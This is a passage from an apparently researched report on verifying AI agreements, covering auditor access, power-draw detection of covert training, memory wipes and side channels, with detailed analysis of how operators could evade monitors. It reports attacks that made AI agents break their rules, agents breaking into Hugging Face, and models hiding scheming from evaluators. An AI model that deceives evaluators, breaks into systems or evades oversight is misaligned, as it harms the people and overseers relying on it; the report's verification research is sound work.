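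The weakness is widespread. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long public contest to make agents running on 22 leading models break their rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the attacks, and nearly 100% of its attacks worked on the agents they tested. If the inspector used an openly available model, an operator could also practise on its own copy until an attack worked.

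Bicakci would strip out invisible text and record anything suspicious before a document reaches the model. This helps against hidden instructions but does not stop misleading text that people can see. Rowstron accepts that some attacks will succeed and relies on deterrence. The operator must commit to a fixed set of files before the audit and sign a record of everything the auditor read, so an attack leaves evidence. But only the operator can read the explanation of the verdict, and it keeps the files. A court could order a company to hand them over, but a state that suspected a rival would have no court that could compel the rival to do so.

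### Giving people direct access

People can investigate oddities that prepared questions would miss. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. METR has also embedded a red-teamer, someone who looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker, at Anthropic, according to *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*.

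An investigation at OpenAI shows how the terms of access can limit what investigators examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators working with METR spent six days at the company. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

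Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, most wants outsiders to examine models during training. It argues that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then learn to hide them before the final tests. It tested intermediate versions of an OpenAI model that had received no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version put its grader's preferences above the developer's 40% of the time and a later version did so 87% of the time, a change that an evaluator would have missed by testing only the finished model.

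Access of this kind is much harder to limit than that of an inspector with four answers. A person who reads a description of a new training method can remember it afterwards, and no filter can erase that memory. Companies can vet evaluators, bind them to secrecy and keep documents on company machines. These measures may be enough when the evaluator is a domestic auditor whose career depends on discretion, but they will not reassure a state that expects the other side's inspectors to report to an intelligence service.

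AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that rival states could accept the risk if they wanted a slowdown badly enough. It proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading laboratories, with broad physical access and read-only access to company communications and work logs. States could begin a slowdown without waiting for years of research on private verification, but each would have to let the other see some of its most valuable secrets.

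A domestic regulator can combine human evaluators with automated inspection. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests that an embedded evaluator study the company's systems, decide which questions matter, and turn each into an automatic check that releases perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the checks still cover the systems in use and look for new questions. Each check would reveal at most 52 bits a year, but the company would still have to trust the evaluator with what they learned on each visit.

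## Measuring power from outside the chip

A training run on undeclared GPUs would leave no record to replay or inspect, but it would use electricity. The year-long forbidden run in the example facility needs about 8,000 GPUs, which would draw about 8 megawatts at roughly a kilowatt each.

A verifier can measure how much power the operator's chips draw without relying on the chips themselves. It can clamp its own meter around a supply cable in an existing data centre and seal the meter against tampering. The readings then bypass the operator's hardware and software, and the meter doesn't handle prompts or weights. Baker and colleagues proposed sensors of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that such sensors would work against a state that disguised its computation. Several papers from autumn 2026 provide quantitative evidence for both views.

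A power meter could help determine how much computation the chips did and what kind it was. So far, it has worked much better for identifying the kind of computation than for measuring the amount.

### One reading, many workloads

A chip's power draw has one part that grows with the amount of computation and another that doesn't:

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

Here *P* is the power, *F* the number of operations a second, *r* the energy that each operation takes, and *P*₀ the overhead, such as idle draw and cooling. If *r* and *P*₀ were fixed, the verifier could work out *F* from the meter reading. But the operator can change both. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100:

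- **Number format:** moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit whole numbers cut the energy per operation by a factor of about 13.5, because shorter numbers use less circuitry.
- **Data:** transistors use energy when they switch. Multiplying zeros switches few of them, while patterns that flip every bit switch many, and this made a difference of about 1.9 times.
- **Voltage:** chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. The computing centre did not let the researchers set the clock, so they used an estimate of 1.5 times from the physics of chips.

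Where the chip stored the data made a difference of only 4%. Across all the combinations measured, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The same reading can therefore correspond to amounts of work that differ by a factor of up to 25.

### Spare energy and spare time

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work the operator could run without raising the verifier's suspicion. They assumed that the verifier had already confirmed, for instance by replay, that the declared work ran and which number format it used. They measured both the declared and the hidden work against the chip's capacity, the most operations it could do in the declared format during the period. If *h* is the declared work and β is the hidden work, each as a share of that capacity, two limits apply.

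The first is energy. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest operator could have produced, so it must allow for declared work at its most expensive and overhead at its highest. An operator that does the same work as cheaply as possible saves the difference and can spend it on hidden work. That gives at most *s* × *h* + *b*, where

*s* = (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden

*b* = Δ*P*₀ / (*r*_hidden × *F*_max)

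In these formulas, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Δ*P*₀ is the range of the overhead in watts, and *F*_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format.

The other limit is time. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h*. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one, the free time has room for (1 − *h*)γ. The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so

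β(*h*) = min[*s* × *h* + *b*, (1 − *h*)γ]

Declaring more work lets the operator hide more undeclared work behind it, but leaves less chip time to run that undeclared work. The worst case for the verifier is the level of declared work at which the amount the operator can hide equals the amount it has time to run.

For the A100, the researchers took declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in 8-bit whole numbers:

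| Quantity | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Range of the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| Top speed, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations a second |
| Top speed, 8-bit | 624 trillion operations a second |
| *s* | (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14 |
| *b* | 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26 |
| γ | 624 / 312 = 2 |

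(In the formula for *b*, the trillions of operations cancel the trillionths of a joule.) The limits meet at *h* = (γ − *b*) / (*s* + γ) ≈ 0.42. At that point, β is 1.16.

At that point, the declared work is 131 trillion operations a second. An honest operator could need up to 287 watts for it, while a cheat could do it with 144. The 143 watts saved, plus 41 watts of overhead, would power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second. The 58% of the time that is free is almost exactly enough to run them.

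β can exceed 1 without the chip exceeding its limits, because β is measured relative to the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations, and the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. In 58% of the period, the chip can therefore do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

The bound takes each quantity at the value that helps the operator most, and perhaps no real program could reach all of those values at once. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, where one run in each pair also contained hidden work. The most they hid without exceeding the verifier's threshold was 41% of the chip's capacity. The declared work in that case used about 22% of capacity, a level at which the bound allows 72% to be hidden.

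The measurements therefore put the true worst case between 0.41 and 1.16. It could be higher if the operator controls the clock speed, and with it the voltage, which the experiments could not vary. If that control doubled *s*, the upper bound would rise to about 1.45. The time limit would still keep it below 2.

### What it takes to tighten the bound

The verifier can exclude more hidden work if it knows more about the chip or makes assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

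| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work took, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Each hidden operation takes at least as much energy as in a measured language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was already loaded and warm, so its overhead varies less | 0.059 |

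Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing it is ready for use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, since a circuit radiates at its switching frequency. The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chip and the operator's differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements from three more A100s were within 2–3% of those from the first, but the researchers did not compare different types of chip. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, the bound would be 0.54.

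The step to 0.071 corrects an assumption that favours the operator too much. The 0.51 picojoules was measured while multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. When the researchers ran an 8-bit version of a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules. This is a fair guide to the energy used by that kind of work, but two configurations of one layer don't establish a minimum for all useful computation. A verifier concerned only about training could instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training usually does. That would lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier also reran the declared work.

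The paper gives no formula for a whole building, but if every GPU in the example facility could hide even 0.059 of its capacity, the hidden total would equal 11,800 GPUs, more than the forbidden training run needs. Measuring total energy can therefore support a limit on computing power, but isn't enough to enforce it.

The experiments may also overstate how well the meter would work in practice. Nvidia has released three newer generations of chips since the A100. The researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter, which they trusted for laboratory purposes, and allowed for an error of 5%. An external meter would also measure losses in power conversion and some of the energy used for cooling, which make *b* larger.

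### The rhythm of training

A meter that takes several readings a second records how the power changes as well as the total. When GPUs train a model together, they compute for part of each step, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange updates. Thousands of GPUs repeat this cycle at the same time, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Servers that answer customers have no shared cycle, since requests start and finish at different times.

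*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a facility's supply could detect the rhythm of training. The researchers had no power recordings from a large data centre, so they simulated them. For training, they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu had built from published measurements to study power grid stability. They built their own model of inference. In the simulated cheating facility, one large training run took 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The honest facility had the same small jobs but ran inference instead of the large training run.

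The rhythm is hard to find because it drifts. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheated chip or a congested cable can change the pace for seconds or hours. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a drifting signal:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
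3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for each jump.
4. Compare the path's average score with a threshold that only 1% of honest recordings exceed.

When the operator did not try to hide, this tracker detected at least 96% of training recordings, even under the strongest simulated drift. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% under moderate drift.

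The meter can be basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle hides the variation within it. At two bytes a reading, two readings a second produce about 350 kilobytes a day, whereas the gateway has to record 80 gigabytes every second.

### What hiding the rhythm costs

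An operator that knows about the meter will try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, including random pauses, useless work during the dips in power, and more unrelated work alongside the training. The tracker still detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of the 46 settings. Random pauses hid at most 24% of recordings, at a setting that made training take more than two and a half times as long.

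Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most recordings. The researchers tried one version that raised the average amount of work per step and one that kept it the same.

| | Larger average step | Same average step |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings that escaped | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
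| Extra compute to train the model equally well | 267% | 93% |

Neither version should slow the GPUs down, but both waste computation, because a very large step makes less progress per token. In a test with a small language model of 30 million weights and 400 million training tokens, training took 93% more computation, which better settings reduced to 81%. If the 93% held at full scale, it would add about 65 million GPU-hours to a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the operator would have to hide about 15,000 GPUs for a year instead of 8,000.

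The verifier combines the results from a day's 288 five-minute recordings into a running score that rises with each suspicious one. The verifier raises an alarm when the score passes a level that an honest facility should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching, however long the verifier watches. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest days triggered an alarm.

More observation doesn't always help, because the chance of detection depends on the pace of the run. At some paces the tracker flagged almost every recording, while at others it flagged hardly more than in an honest facility. If every recording had an independent 27% chance of detection, almost no run would escape for a day, yet 13% did. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that 25 of the 200 simulated runs would have escaped this test however long it continued. They drew the pace of each run at random, so an operator that knew the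 detector could choose a favourable pace and escape more often than these runs did.

Power use at honest facilities can also rise and fall regularly. In another simulation, classifiers that combined the tracker's score with similar measures misclassified several harmless loads as training at least 97% of the time. These included inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, a repeating program unrelated to AI, and an oscillation in a GPU's power control. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

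Large batteries between the GPUs and the meter could remove the rhythm altogether by charging during the dips and discharging during the peaks. The study did not simulate this. Grid operators already want data centres to smooth their demand, so batteries would not be evidence of cheating. The verifier could put its meter on the GPUs' side of the batteries, or measure the power flowing into and out of them, which would have to follow the same rhythm.

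### A probe on a single GPU

A sensor on one GPU can record much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the power draw falls briefly at the end of each step, when the GPU updates the weights. The draw falls because memory speed limits that operation.

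They then tried four disguises, which reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the other, which mixed inference with training that changes only a small part of the model, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

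A classifier that learns what training looks like may fail against a disguise that nobody thought to show it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and taught a detector only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 while it was idle, reading prompts, generating replies, training a model or running other programs. The method has three parts:

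1. The software reduces each five-second window to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its size.
2. An *isolation forest*, a standard method for finding unusual data, learns from recordings of permitted work. It makes many random divisions of the data and gives a high score to windows that few divisions are enough to separate from the rest.
3. Further recordings of permitted work set the threshold above which the detector flags a window.

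The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise that were new to it. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a day of recordings in which he had hidden training between periods of inference. The detector caught all 188 episodes, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The GPU was active for only half an hour of that time, so the result provides little evidence about a busy server. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. The margin was also thin, since a few windows of permitted work scored higher than the lowest-scoring window of hidden training.

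### When the reference recordings are wrong

The detector can only be as reliable as its reference, the recordings that define permitted work. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's own machine, which gives the operator a chance to interfere. Kimpson tested the effect of changing the reference in several ways.

| Fault in the reference | Result |
|---|---|
| The inspectors record only the generation of replies | The alarm is on for 99.97% of idle time |
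| The detector learns only from the generation of replies, but idle recordings help to set the threshold | The detector misses all 188 hidden episodes and raises no false alarms |
| Training makes up 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | The detector misses the best-hidden training completely |
| Training makes up 7% of the recordings that the detector learns from | The detector misses ordinary training of the whole model |

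The fault in the first row is annoying but safe, because inspectors would soon notice a constant alarm. The others are dangerous because the detector raises no alarm and appears to be working. In the third case, a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recordings was enough to cause the fault.

The verifier can test the detector by running some ordinary training. This would expose the fault in the second row, where the detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the one in the third row, where it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed disguised training. The test has to resemble the best disguise the operator might use, and the verifier may not know what that is.

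Preventing the corruption is safer. Inspectors could supervise the recording and use only work that a replay has confirmed. They would also have to record on several days, because a short reference recorded in one session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference run on other days.

A commercial service would make this harder. The reference has to include every permitted workload, and when Kimpson left out prompt processing, the detector flagged all prompt processing. Kimpson's permitted work came from a single model with 168 million weights. A provider that serves dozens of models and often updates its software might need new recordings every few weeks, and each recording session would give it another chance to secretly include training.

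### Why a weak bound and a good detector are compatible

A detector can catch almost all training even though an energy total can't exclude a whole extra machine's worth of work, because the two results concern different properties of the power signal. The energy bound uses only the total and assumes the operator can choose any data, number format and voltage. The detectors look mainly at how the power changes over time. An operator can make training use less energy, but the training run still has to update the weights, and large groups of GPUs still have to wait for each other.

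This determines which rules a power meter can help to check. If the operator has promised not to train models at a facility, the timing of the power draw is good evidence. If the rule is a ceiling on total computing power, the check has to use the energy total, which gives only the weak bound. Some rules would need both timing and energy. For example, an agreement might allow small fine-tuning jobs but forbid large training runs, and detecting the rhythm of training doesn't show how big the run is. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that measuring its size would bring back the energy problem.

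A forbidden model that serves customers does the same kind of work as an approved model, and none of these studies tested whether a meter could distinguish the two. To detect that violation, the verifier still needs recorded traffic and replay.

### How far the results apply

All of these numbers come from simulations or from single GPUs. Nobody has yet published a test of an outside meter on a large cluster training a frontier model. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs but say they don't yet have the equipment. Their simulation of training has some support from published measurements, but they have not compared their model of inference with any real recordings. If the power draw of real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

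The size of the forbidden run also matters. In the simulation, it took 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and the smallest share tested was 20%. A year-long run in the example facility would take about 4%. A meter for every 40,000 GPUs would bring the share back to 20%, but only if the operator kept the run on GPUs that share a meter. The published results don't show whether facility meters would work against an operator that spread its training evenly over the building.

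The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Kimpson is the lead author of three, all preprints, and Baker and Graham are co-authors of two. Baker also led the earlier report that proposed outside sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp are a separate team, but Kulp also worked on that report, and both H200 studies used equipment from Amodo Design.

The closest thing to an independent check gave mixed results. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and applied it to his own recordings. The version trained on disguised runs caught all the training he ran alongside inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without them rarely made that mistake but completely missed the best-hidden run. Both teams used the same type of GPU, so these errors are likely to be worse across different machines. A verifier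 should test any detector on the hardware and workloads it will monitor before relying on it.

### What a power trace can give away

A sufficiently detailed recording of a chip's power draw can reveal some of the text it is processing. *Side-channel attacks* recover secrets from physical signals such as power draw or radio emissions, and researchers have used them against AI models for years. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (October 2026) summarises attacks that recovered models' designs, their weights and users' private inputs from several kinds of chip.

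Other results give a sense of the range:

- *Energon* (2025) found that the power draw of a data-centre GPU differed with a model's number of layers and other features of its design, which could help an observer to identify the model.
- *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered words that a small language model was generating, and some of the meaning of the prompts, from the electromagnetic emissions of an ordinary processor.
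- *TranScope* (2026) found that a processor's power draw differed by 2.6% to 4.5% between text that had been in a model's training data and text that had not.

Distance may offer only limited protection, since *Kraken* (2026) describes electromagnetic attacks on neural networks both at close range and from farther away. But many of these experiments used small models or simple chips. A large server handling dozens of requests at once would probably blur the signal of each one, and a meter for a whole building would blur it much more.

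The number of readings limits how much data can leak. The table shows how long it would take to send out the 16 trillion bits of a large model if each reading had 16 bits and every bit carried part of the model.

| Sensor | Most it could carry | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Facility meter, 2 readings a second | 32 bits a second | 16,000 years |
| Kimpson's probe on one GPU, 200,000 readings a second | 3.2 million bits a second | 58 days |
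| Gargiulo and Kulp's probe on one GPU, 10 million readings a second | 160 million bits a second | 28 hours |

Real leakage would be far lower, because noise and ordinary work account for most of each reading. Only a chip sabotaged to vary its power draw could come close to these limits. But the table shows why the operator has more reason to object to a fast probe than to a slow meter. Fast probes also give the verifier a lot of data to handle. If every GPU in the example facility had one like Kimpson's, they would produce 80 gigabytes a second, as much as the gateway records.

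The parties can remove much of the detail in the power signal before anyone records it. A filter on the facility meter could block changes faster than about two cycles a second, leaving little besides the rhythm of training. The meter would then need about four readings a second instead of two. On a single GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, which is still about 39,000 a second.

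The power readings probably reveal too much to share with a rival, so a sealed device should analyse them on site and release only an alarm or an all-clear. To investigate an alarm, inspectors would need the recording itself, which the device could store encrypted until both sides agreed to open it in the auditing environment.

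## Looking for hidden memory, links and sites

Besides electricity, a training run that appears in no record would need memory to hold its model, chip time that the declared work didn't use, and a way to get data past the network taps. A verifier can look for signs of all of these inside a declared building, but it also has to consider that the chips may be in an undeclared one.

### Filling the memory

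A server whose memory is full of random numbers has no room for a secret model. The verifier can require the operator to overwrite all of a server's memory with random numbers at an agreed time, then ask for the numbers stored at randomly chosen places. If the operator left 1% of the memory unchanged, checking 300 places would reveal this with 95% probability. Afterwards, the operator reloads the approved model through the gateway, which records the transfer. A secret training run would lose its progress unless the operator had a copy elsewhere and a way to bring it back.

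The verifier could send the random numbers over the network, but filling a rack's 500 terabytes over an ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo Design had the machine generate them instead, as samdorey explained in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine fills its memory with hashes calculated from it. A cheat might keep only the seed and calculate each number when the verifier asked for it. To prevent this, each number depends on earlier ones:

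*L*(*n*) = H(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

Here *L*(*n*) is the number at position *n*, H is a hash function, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the positions that feed into *n*. Rebuilding a missing number requires rebuilding others first. The wipe is secure if *q* < γ, where *q* is the number of hashes a cheat can compute before the deadline and γ is the fewest it would need. The test server's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, and the team allowed one millisecond for each reply, so *q* was 40,900. They set γ at 65,536.

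Some of the numbers are easy to rebuild, so the machine has to discard them and store only the hard ones. If 130 gigabytes of memory were treated as a single block, the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it stored, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks, each just hard enough to satisfy the condition, greatly reduced the time.

| What the operator wipes | Result | Basis |
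|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, a very small computer | More than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, and the whole attached drive | Measured |
| One 1-terabyte solid-state drive | About 95 minutes | Measured |
| Working memory of a GB200 tray, a server with four GPUs | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on H200 hardware |
| The same tray with 15 terabytes of drives | Possibly more than 24 hours | Estimate |

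Cankaya gives similar figures, with tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole pod (a group of racks) and hours for its solid-state drives. The drives are slow because they don't sustain their advertised speed. The drive Amodo tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over the full terabyte.

If the example facility wiped its working memory once a month, it would lose 43 minutes of sales, worth about $2 million or 0.1% of the month's revenue. Wiping the drives as well could take a day and cost about $70 million. But if the drives were skipped, the operator could keep hidden data on them, and 15 terabytes of drive space could hold seven copies of a trillion-weight model. The operator could avoid most of the cost by using servers without drives and keeping its storage behind a tapped link. Amodo plans to study such layouts.

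Some memory can't be wiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. Amodo expects to get this below 1 gigabyte per tray. Across the example facility's 50,000 trays, 1 gigabyte each would total 50 terabytes, which could hold four complete checkpoints of a trillion-weight training run. The verifier should therefore also query the machine about the leftover space, since it knows what most of the contents should be.

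### Telling one server's memory from another's

An operator could pass a memory test by keeping the random numbers on a neighbouring machine and fetching them on request. Cankaya proposes to catch this by timing the reply. A server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while fetching data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds, at least ten times as long. On a carefully tuned connection, the network card's delay varies by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the extra time should be detectable.

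The probe has to be very close to the server, because each switch between them adds variation to the timing. Using one probe for each group of tightly linked GPUs would be cheaper than using one per server, which would be expensive, but it couldn't distinguish between machines within the group. Cankaya wrote in June 2026 that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet used a timing probe anywhere on a network to tell two servers' memories apart.

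Amodo's experiments did not attempt this. Their one-millisecond deadline is short enough to stop a cheat from recalculating a number, but a neighbouring machine could send that number hundreds of times in the same period, so the memory of all connected machines has to be full at the same moment. With finer timing, or if inspectors unplugged the cables between pods, the operator could wipe one pod at a time and keep serving customers from the rest.

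Researchers have had more success at close range. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) checked a small ARM-based board for malicious software by timing repeated calculations over its fast memory. Anything hidden had to move to slower memory outside the chip, which delayed the answer. They could detect a single added instruction. But checking 192 kilobytes took about ten seconds, and the timer was beside the board on a dedicated connection. Amodo's example involves 130 gigabytes, about 700,000 times as much.

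*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparable test for GPUs, which uses the speed of a hashing task to infer whether data is in the GPU's own memory or outside it. The test doesn't require trusting the GPU or its host computer, but the paper describes its measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Cankaya also listed a forthcoming study called "computational accounting", which would fill every level of memory over a network and query it under a deadline.

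### Accounting for the chips' time

Memory tests show what a machine holds at one moment. To check what it did the rest of the time, the verifier can compare the declared output with what the hardware could have produced. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough of the declared work passes replay, the operator can't have had time or spare hardware for anything else. This holds only if the declared work uses nearly all of the machines' capacity.

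At full speed, the example facility would produce 34.6 trillion tokens a day. Suppose its verified records account for 31.1 trillion, or 90%. The missing 10% equals the output of 20,000 GPUs, two and a half times as many as the year-long forbidden run needs. To rule out that run, the operator would have to declare at least 33.2 trillion tokens a day or explain what the other GPUs were doing.

The calculation is very sensitive to the assumed top speed. If better software could get 2,100 tokens a second from each GPU instead of 2,000, an operator declaring full output would still have the equivalent of 9,500 GPUs to spare. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable performance of a given workload is an open research problem. Exact replay should help, because it can confirm the batch sizes and software that the operator used. Cankaya suggests using these details in a simulation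 of the hardware to work out how busy its processors and memory were.

Honest operators have idle GPUs too, since demand falls at night and machines break. The operator could switch off whole racks, which an outside power meter can confirm. Otherwise the verifier could give the idle chips something to do. Monfared and colleagues tested three kinds of timed task for this purpose:

- **Matrix multiplication:** the GPU multiplies two large random grids of numbers. This uses the same circuits as AI work, and the verifier can check the answer cheaply.
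- **Hash puzzles:** the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which takes many guesses in parallel.
- **Delay functions:** the GPU performs a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result, so extra chips can't speed up the chain.

A late answer to a task suggests that the GPU was busy with something else. But an operator could pause its hidden work whenever a task arrived, so occasional tasks only show that the GPU was available at those moments. Continuous tasks would leave less capacity for hidden work, but running them on 20,000 idle GPUs would use about 20 megawatts without producing anything useful. Switching the GPUs off is better when the operator can do without them.

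### Paths around the taps

The gateway records only what passes through its cables. An operator who hid a transmitter in a server could try to send data by radio, through the power supply or as vibrations in a pipe. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects figures for how much data these paths can carry. Cankaya wrote it after three weeks of reading the published research.

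| Path | Capacity in bits a second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 100,000 | Through 15 cm of concrete |
| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 | Over 6 m, with specialised equipment |
| Ultrasound in metal | 17 million | Through 6 cm of steel |
| Power cables | 1,000 | Using software alone; several million with a hidden modem |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands | Calculated, not measured |
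| Magnetic fields | 40 | Over 1.5 m, through a metal cage |

A link carrying 17 million bits a second could transmit a trillion-weight model in 11 days. Magnetic signals can pass through metal that blocks radio, but only at frequencies so low that they carry very little data.

The defences follow from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

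*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Shielding reduces *S*, filters reduce *B*, and a transmitter of random noise increases *N*.

Filters on power cables typically leave a band of about 10,000 hertz open, because blocking everything would waste power. If signal and noise are equally strong, each cable can carry 10,000 bits a second, and the 64 cables that supply a group of eight racks can carry 640,000. If the verifier adds noise 1,000 times as strong as the signal, the capacity falls to about 14 bits a second per cable, or 900 for the group.

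The verifier may still be able to detect the signal, because it knows what noise it is making and can subtract that noise from its sensors' readings. Ordinary radio equipment has reduced such noise by a factor of about 8,000. Alternatively, the verifier can switch off the noise for brief moments that the operator can't predict and listen for anything unusual.

Blocking hidden links through sound and cooling water requires physical breaks. Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibrations from passing between racks. Cooling water can fall through open air inside a clear tank, which interrupts both sound and electrical signals. A sheet-steel enclosure around each group of eight racks blocks most radio and airborne ultrasound, although it needs openings for air, cables and water.

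MIRI estimates that the parts for an enclosure around eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The example facility would need about 350 enclosures, costing $12 million to $52 million in total. The main uncertainty is the price of the power filters, which manufacturers now make largely by hand in small numbers. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart completely could destroy $40 million of hardware. If 4% of racks contained hidden equipment, a random sample of ten would have only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

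No one has built the whole arrangement and tested it against attacks, so the figures show only what each part could do on its own.

### What a few kilobits a second allow

Existing secure rooms block leaks much more completely, but they are too expensive and slow to build around every AI cluster. MIRI therefore accepts leaks of up to a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to transfer, and the trillion-weight model about a century. An operator that lost a secret model in a memory wipe couldn't reload it in any useful time, so the cap and the wipe make each other more effective. The cap would also rule out ordinary large-scale training across separate enclosures.

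But the limit applies to each enclosure separately, and the example facility has 350. If each held a copy of the same model and sent out a different part, the whole model could leave the facility in about 15 weeks.

Text is a more serious problem, as it was at the gateway. At 5,000 bits a second each, four enclosures could carry the whole influence campaign of a million messages a day. The operator could write the messages with the approved model, which a memory wipe would leave in place. Enforcing a ban on such campaigns would require a far lower cap.

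### Chips in undeclared buildings

An operator might try to avoid these checks by putting its secret cluster somewhere else or spreading the chips over many small sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a few companies have the computing power for the largest models, which narrows the search. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of finding unauthorised data centres.

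| Evidence | What it can reveal | When it may fail | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment, deliveries and waste heat | The site is underground or releases its heat into water | Low; needs no consent |
| Energy records | A large, unexplained demand for electricity | The site is inside a power plant or resembles other heavy industry | Low to moderate, depending on who supplies the data |
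| Customs and sales records | More chips entering a region than its declared sites need | The chips are old or made locally | Moderate; exposes trade secrets |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | The buyer uses shell companies | Moderate; exposes private transactions |
| Whistleblowers | The site's location and purpose | Few people know, or they can't report safely | Low for the site, high for the person |
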